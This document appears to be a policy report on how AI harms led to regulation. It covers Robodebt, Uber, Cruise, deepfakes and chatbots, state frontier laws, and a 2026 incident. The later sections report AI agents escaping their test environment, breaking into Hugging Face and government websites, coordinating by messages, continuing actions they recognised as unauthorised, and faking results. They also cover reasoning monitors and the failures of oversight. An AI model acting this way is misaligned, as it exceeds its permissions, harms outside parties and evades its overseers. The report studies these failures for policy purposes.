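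Researchers who want to know whether a failure is possible have to search for the conditions that cause it. Showing that it is possible is enough when the danger is a hostile hacker, because hackers search for those conditions too. With misalignment, officials also need to know how often the conditions arise in ordinary use, which a staged case can't show. This objection is somewhat weaker when a system is used at large scale, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about a thousand times in a billion. Still, Summerfield and his colleagues are right to ask for proper comparison groups, which would also make the experiments more persuasive to officials.

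Sponsors of exercises and demonstrations usually have something to gain from them. Minihan was asking for a larger budget, Dark Winter's organisers ran a centre devoted to biological attacks, and Anthropic sells the models whose power it warns about. Such interests can distort the remedy even when the warning is sound. Jerome Hauer, who took part in Dark Winter and later led the government's work on public health emergencies, opposed Cheney's office when it pushed to vaccinate the whole population against smallpox. He thought the vaccine's risks outweighed the threat and that the fixation on smallpox was crowding out other planning (Scahill, in *Germ Boys and Yes Men*). The best answer is for someone without the same interest to repeat the test. The AI Security Institute did this with Mythos Preview and confirmed that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks, although the institute still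 depended on Anthropic for access.

Repeated alarms may also teach people to stop listening, particularly if each new model arrives with a warning and nothing terrible follows. The history of computer security suggests that forgetting is the more common problem. In 1997 most of Hamre's colleagues had never heard of the 1984 directive, and they were not tired of warnings about hackers. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* describes what followed their own exercise under the heading "Back to sleep". Officials change jobs, so their successors need to see the failure again. Banks still take stress tests seriously after years of them, because a bad result raises the capital they must hold. No minister or department faced a comparable penalty for failing to carry out the recommendations of Cygnus.

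## Did early AI harms lead to regulation, 2016 to 2025?

By the end of 2025, AI and simpler automated systems had killed a pedestrian, driven families into debt and been used to imitate the American president's voice. Most of the best-known cases led to some official response, and several led to binding rules, but those rules seldom covered more than the kind of harm that prompted them. Lawmakers wrote the broader laws on frontier models mainly because they feared future harms.

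| Harm | Main response | Delay | Binding? | Did it meet the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, from 2016 | Government stopped the scheme and repaid the money | Three years | Yes, for this scheme | Yes, for this scheme |
| Dutch childcare-benefits scandal | Cabinet resigned, families received compensation | Over three years from an official warning | Partly | Partly, EU rules on such systems are postponed |
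| Uber test-car death, 2018 | Arizona suspended Uber's testing, then a federal order on reporting crashes | Eight days, then three years | Yes | Partly, companies report only after a crash |
| Clearview's face database, exposed in 2020 | European fines, then an EU ban | Five years to the ban | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes |
| Cruise accident, October 2023 | California suspended the company's permits | 22 days | Yes | Yes |
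| New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | Ruling that cloned voices fall under robocall law | 18 days | Yes | Only for phone calls |
| Sexual deepfakes, from 2017 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Over seven years | Yes | Partly, it covers publishing but not the tools |
| Teenagers' deaths linked to chatbots, from 2023 | California's companion-chatbot law, October 2025 | About two years | Yes | Partly |

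Like the historical cases, these are famous partly because officials responded to them.

### Cars and permits

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, and the employee at the wheel was looking at her phone.

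The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to make developers submit safety assessments, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in 2025 it relaxed some reporting requirements.

California had more power over Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because, it said, the company had not shown it the video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

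*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares reports of self-driving incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes, new rules and company decisions. The changes it reports around two federal policy documents, from 2016 and 2017, could easily be due to chance. Its explanation is that companies react to a death almost at once, as Uber did by suspending testing within nine days, so the following months include both the shock and the response. It finds clearer effects for deepfakes, where the industry did not show similar restraint when new generators arrived. Officials can suspend a robotaxi company's permit, but they have no similar power over anonymous people who make fake images at home.

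### Debts that people did not owe

Robodebt was AI at most in a loose sense. The Australian government took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their A$26,000 total averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have earned that much in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove otherwise.

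Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this averaging would need a change in the law. Officials went ahead anyway, and the scheme ran until a legal challenge in 2019 forced the government to concede. It repaid more than A$700 million to several hundred thousand people. A royal commission reported in 2023, and the government accepted nearly all of its recommendations, at least in principle.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking, and non-Dutch nationality raised a claimant's risk score. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, but the cabinet did not resign until January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

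The model selected families for investigation, but officials and courts ruined them by enforcing an all-or-nothing rule on repayment. A law on algorithms could therefore fix only part of the problem. The EU has still written one. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, some systems that control access to essential services count as high-risk, but the special requirements for high-risk systems now start only in December 2027.

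### Faces, voices and chatbots

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service that it sold to police. After the *New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total, most of which the company has not paid. The EU's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping took effect in February 2025. In the United States, the most effective law against Clearview was a biometric privacy act that Illinois had passed in 2008. Campaigners used it to win a settlement that stopped the company selling its database to most private buyers nationwide.

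On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need consent to use them. The ruling did not cover fake videos online. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, claimed he had wanted to show the need for regulation. The FCC fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges.

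The three fastest responses were Arizona's suspension of Uber's testing, the robocall ruling and the Cruise suspension, and in each case officials used powers they already had. Victims waited much longer when legislators had to write new laws. People began using AI to swap faces into pornography in 2017, and for years the typical victim had no national law to use. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and they stayed on Snapchat for months until a senator's office intervened. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request, but it doesn't ban the software that makes them. The EU went further in 2026, after users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had made large numbers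 of sexualised images of real people. Its ban on systems that generate such material took effect on 2 December.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Two months later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and keep sexual material from them. Families can sue for violations. On the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless companies could show that the chatbots were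 not foreseeably capable of certain harms.

### What the incident counts can show

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026.

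These figures can't show how fast the harm is growing, because people also use AI far more and journalists write about it more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages an incident must pass before it appears in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the report must reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If, for illustration, half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, the database would contain one in 64.

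Incident databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. They are likely to record dramatic harm to an English speaker who complains loudly, and unlikely to record a biased decision that the victim never learns about. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that one database listed the United States alone as the location of 46.9 percent of its incidents. Databases that define an incident as a single event also tend to miss harm that accumulates, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence on chatbots, which rarely produces an event that anyone can report.

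Legislators read the same newspapers, so their laws probably share this bias. Harm that builds up slowly leads to little legislation unless somebody dies or sues. Some of the databases include near misses, which is an advantage over the law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm.

### Laws against dangers still to come

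| Law | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on some uses, duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models | Partly in force, with the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety tests, annual outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
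| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act's risk categories mostly anticipated harms, though existing harms such as Clearview's shaped particular bans. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. They had seen a striking new capability, but nobody had yet traced a disaster to it.

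Carrying out the Act has proved harder than passing it. The European standards bodies were supposed to define what compliance with the high-risk rules means by April 2025, then by August 2025, but missed both dates and published the first standard only in October 2026. The delay was one of the official reasons for a 2026 amending law that postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the EU has only given itself more time. Postponing the rules is less serious than repealing them, but it gives companies another chance to ask for changes before they have to comply.

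California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, although no AI catastrophe had prompted it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, and asked a group of experts for advice. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then expanded another bill, SB 53, to include their recommendations on transparency (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after lobbying by technology companies had weakened it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier draft had required outside audits.

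SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The law therefore lets companies choose their own safety practices but requires them to publish their plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

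New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026, and Illinois has enacted a similar law. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), these incidents include loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if someone is injured or dies.

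Aviation's reporting system is most useful for events that hurt nobody, so this definition excludes much of what regulators would want to know. The main exception is deception, which companies may have to report in California even if nobody is injured. New York's reports are also exempt from its public records law. Secrecy may make companies more candid, as it does pilots, but NASA publishes anonymous versions of pilots' reports so that others can learn from them. California plans to publish only an annual summary of its incident reports, without company names.

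New York is still building the means to enforce its law. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November.

No American law yet sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two more Californian laws, signed in 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. In November 2026, after AI models had broken out of test environments and into outside systems, experts advising the state recommended mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The legislature has not yet adopted these measures, which resemble those Newsom vetoed in 2024.

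### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and the federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to block state regulation that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

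The threat of lawsuits can lead a state to change a law that an executive order can't repeal. In 2024, Colorado passed an act against discrimination by automated systems. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices to the public, after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued but before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law had never taken effect, so this rollback did not come from the usual fading of memory.

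Federal pre-emption of state AI laws need not reduce safety. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required audits of the leading laboratories every six months, which no state law does (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). The pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger rules. That version has better prospects because Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but it still needs the support of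 the Senate and the president.

### Barnett's "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett, who found the error about Japan in Yudkowsky's book, argued in 2023 that stories of AI catastrophe usually assume, without saying so, that people will ignore the danger, leaving a few far-sighted researchers to save them. He called this assumption "inattentive humanity". In one story he quoted, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert, a critic of the story, who replied that oil spills are familiar and that people would worry far more about a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

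Barnett thought the assumption came from an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team building a "brain in a box in a basement", which might improve itself within weeks or hours. Society could hardly regulate a system it didn't know about. But companies were releasing increasingly capable systems to millions of people, and politicians were paying attention. Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, hearings in Congress, and a statement by leading scientists that AI posed a risk of extinction. All this happened in 2023, when AI had done relatively little harm, and he attributed it mainly to impressive new language models.

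Barnett expected rules to grow stricter and broader as AI improved. Oliver Habryka, a pessimist, had told him that governments would never require tests able to catch a model that deceives its testers. Barnett disagreed because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI would improve visibly over years and so give researchers time to demonstrate its failures, and because nearly everyone has reason to care about not being killed. He saw a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Such rules might require testing a model in a simulated world, questioning it after altering its weights, or examining its internal workings.

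Barnett acknowledged that this might not be enough, because deception might be so hard to detect that no ordinary regulation could cope. He saw no strong evidence for that, and worried more about hasty, badly designed laws, such as a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody was copying anything unlawfully. He urged people concerned about AI to work on the quality of regulation, since much of it would come without them. He has since argued that governments are more likely to regulate AI too much than too little, and he has co-founded an AI company, which gives him an interest in the question.

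Three years on, he has been right about attention. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are in force, all without a mass disaster to prompt them. The stories he criticised would not have led us to expect this.

His forecast of steadily stricter rules has been less accurate. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The requirement ended because of an election, and nobody had shown that it was harmful or useless. Three days later Trump signed another order telling agencies to remove obstacles to AI innovation. Presidents can issue orders quickly and cancel their predecessors' orders just as easily, so Biden's order was weak evidence of lasting change even in 2023.

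No American rule meets the terms of Barnett's forecast about deception. California's law comes closest, but it requires companies to report only some deception after it happens and does not specify how to look for it. The audits in the Obernolte–Trahan draft might eventually meet those terms, depending on what the auditors had to test. With eight years left, and after the 2026 breaches and the voluntary White House accord that followed, the lower end of his range looks defensible. The upper end seems too high, since Congress has yet to pass any rule of this kind.

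### Do narrow harms produce only narrow laws?

In the United States, most early AI harms did lead to regulation, but the rules were narrow. A faked phone call led to a ruling on phone calls, and fake nude images led to the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images. In these cases legislators could identify the victims, and few powerful companies stood to lose much. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) finds that American legislative proposals in general tend to be tailored to specific uses and industries.

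In Europe, scandals over facial recognition and government benefits helped to shape a general AI law because the Commission was already writing one. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, and it suggests that a law's breadth depends more on which proposals are already in preparation than on the size of the harm. But broad laws have been harder to enact and carry out. The EU postponed much of its AI Act, Colorado replaced its AI law, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, while the narrow rules on robocalls and intimate images have stayed in place.

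A narrow law can also be the right answer. A law requiring the removal of fake photographs of schoolgirls doesn't need to deal with superintelligence, and one that covered everything would probably have taken longer to help the victims. But a collection of such laws doesn't add up to a rule about frontier models. The chatbot deaths came closest to raising the larger issue of whether a company should sell a system whose behaviour it can't predict. No developer meant its product to deepen a child's despair, so if the lawsuits are right, a system behaved in ways its makers neither intended nor reliably controlled. California's legislators responded with rules on suicide prevention, reminders and sexual content, but did not address the larger issue.

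## What changed after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, during OpenAI's security tests, some of its AI models got out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI published a detailed account, paused training twice and signed a safety accord with President Trump and five other companies. OpenAI took nearly all of these steps voluntarily, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

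### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version of events. In late May one of its teams noticed that models under test were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In early July the models' activity took down an internal system. Security staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed. The managers in charge of the repair did not know how significant the first team's observations were.

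Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's security tools raised another alarm on 19 July. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned of its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that they no longer worked. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and in August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

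OpenAI began stopping the tests at least seven weeks after the first sighting. Before the crash of TWA 514 in 1974, one airline similarly knew of the hazard while the others did not, but this time the warning did not spread even within a single company. Commercial pressure may have played a part too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Boeing had responded in much the same way to Ed Pierson's warnings.

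In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. By mid-September Anthropic had reported four cases. That month Google published disclosures of its own, and OpenAI added that its models had entered or probed other outside systems, including American and Australian government websites.

### What OpenAI changed

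On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The technical report, published on 26 August, found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of their environment, which may have made the later break-in more likely. OpenAI had also run these tests without the safeguards that protect its public products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's standard setup, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

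OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert was also not enough to stop the tests on 27 June, when people saw one and let them continue.

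A second rule deals with that problem: OpenAI staff who receive the most severe kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule requires evidence to continue, which is the safer default when an alarm is ambiguous. By contrast, two days after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA was still refusing to ground the aircraft because it saw "no basis" for doing so. However, OpenAI can change its own rule, and only OpenAI knows how often its staff follow it.

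Despite the August measures, OpenAI again halted training of its most capable models in September. Lau and colleagues date the halt to 25 September, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says it lasted from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

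The November document also describes safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This comes closer to double-loop learning than the rest of the response, because it makes OpenAI ask whether to proceed at all. The closest thing in aviation is certification, though there the FAA makes the final decision.

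OpenAI wrote in August that these steps involved "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved staff from other work to security and alignment. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's stock market listing in late September until it could "make confident safety decisions". But investors do not seem to have been frightened off. The same article mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

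### Congress runs out of time

Legislators had proposals ready, as Kingdon's theory would predict. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was due to introduce a bill requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). By mid-September senators were also negotiating a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own safety bill.

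None of the bills had a date for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged on 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Around the same day, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, has not become law either.

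Warner tried the same procedure on 29 September with another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection does not show that a majority opposed the bill, but talks between the parties had also stalled by then. Senators were about to leave Washington to campaign, and earlier that month the president had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognized problem and several proposed solutions, but not the political conditions for passing one.

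The executive branch had already set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, under an order of 2 June, but hardly anyone outside it knew how the review worked. On 4 August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats asked the administration to explain its standards (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Five weeks later, a group of advocacy organisations was still asking the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

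States had more room to act. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Florida then sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. California signed its two laws on AI auditors in September, with OpenAI's support. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do.

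### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from the administration's new term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

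1. Internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

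The accord's first layer directly addresses what happened in July, whereas much crisis legislation fails to address the crisis that prompted it. But the accord adds no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to make the measures law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

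Until December the commitments had no dates. Trump had by then created a task force under the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on a timetable with them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and there is no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

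The auditors will also depend on the companies that hire them. Like the airlines that hired their own passenger screeners before 2001, an AI company has reason to choose an undemanding auditor unless the government or the public can see the audit results.

### How it compares with an air crash

Aviation's learning cycle works because different people hold different powers. In the Hugging Face case OpenAI held most of them.

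| Step | Airline crash in the United States | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | The NTSB, which is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the FAA | OpenAI, and three outside researchers at its invitation |
| Who publishes? | The NTSB | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers |
| Who has to answer the findings? | The Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | Nobody |
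| Who can stop operations? | The FAA, which can ground a fleet | OpenAI |
| Who checks the remedy? | The NTSB and the FAA | Auditors that the companies will choose |

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, because the first data proved incomplete and OpenAI asked them back. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that the researchers found about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

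OpenAI set the limits of the independent investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sightings in late May and the last week before OpenAI intervened, when the models broke into the company's own research systems. It examines what the agents did, not the decisions of OpenAI's managers. NTSB investigators would have asked why the staff on call let the tests continue, and could have demanded the records. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the researchers state that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

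Investigators had good evidence because the models had written out their reasoning as they worked, much like a cockpit recording. Investigators could read some agents noting that an action was probably unauthorised and then carrying on, while others refused to join in. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that developers can trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause. OpenAI could name kinds of behaviour that training had encouraged, but it could say only that they "may have contributed", and it can't inspect the model for the fault as a mechanic inspects a wing.

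Nothing like Annex 13 kept the investigation separate from legal proceedings, either. OpenAI published its account in the same week that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, so its lawyers had good reason to be careful. Companies that cooperate also face legal risk. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic, and Altman matched the promise. Within days, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever its merits, such a suit could discourage the kind of cooperation that made the airlines' safety team work.

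Existing reporting rules fit this incident badly. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, and the European Union's reporting duties may not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, there would have been no outside company like Hugging Face to announce a break-in, and it is not clear how soon the public would have heard.

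METR has since proposed something closer to the aviation model. It wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would have enough access to run the models and study the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. Congress would probably have to pass a law before these researchers could demand access the way the NTSB can.

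### Hype, or a quick response?

Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, thinks the public took the wrong lesson from the break-in. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), published in Lawfare a week after OpenAI's announcement, she argues that the real problem is self-serving hype. A company that describes its models as dangerously capable is also advertising them, and she argues that this hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

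Much of what emerged in August supports her. The failures included a warning that never reached the right managers, an alert that staff discounted and monitoring that nobody had switched on. Any large company could fail in these ways. Some of the proposed remedies look misdirected. A kill switch would not have helped on 27 June, because OpenAI could already stop the tests and its staff chose not to. A rule about who must be told and when tests must stop would have been more useful.

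Her argument is weaker on the models themselves. Nobody told them to attack another company, and OpenAI found that its training had encouraged some of the behaviour. Better security would have contained the models but not made them less inclined to break out. OpenAI's interest in looking powerful also doesn't explain why it published a 37-page account of its own mistakes while Alabama was investigating it. The outside researchers, who had less to gain, found that the attack was larger than people had thought.

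On the other hand, the response was arguably fast by historical standards. OpenAI published its findings 36 days after admitting responsibility, and the accord came 34 days after that. Congress took 16 months to act after the Cerritos collision and 26 months after the first 737 MAX crash, and even the hotline took eight months. Nobody died in this case, yet the companies stopped work they considered valuable.

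This is a fair point about the companies, but it compares promises with laws. The earlier reforms bound people who would have preferred to do less. Voluntary cooperation can work, as the airlines' safety team showed, but the FAA could impose measures that the team's members failed to agree on. No regulator has that power over the accord's signatories. Still, less than five months have passed, and most of the earlier reforms would also have looked unfinished at that stage. Congress can take up the bills again in 2027, but the break-in will be old news by then, and Kingdon's theory gives little reason to expect senators to be more willing than they were in September.

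## Does advanced AI leave time to learn from failure?

Every reform described so far came from people who had survived a failure and could try again. A pessimist can accept these cases and still doubt that they apply to AI, if the failure that matters most is one that nobody survives.

### Only one attempt

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people manage most risks by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. He argued that this cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to do better. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applied this to institutions, arguing that the laws, norms and agencies that protect people grew out of long trial and error and so suit dangers that strike repeatedly. Humanity has no past extinction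 of its own to learn from, and this isn't reassuring, because anyone alive to check would find the same.

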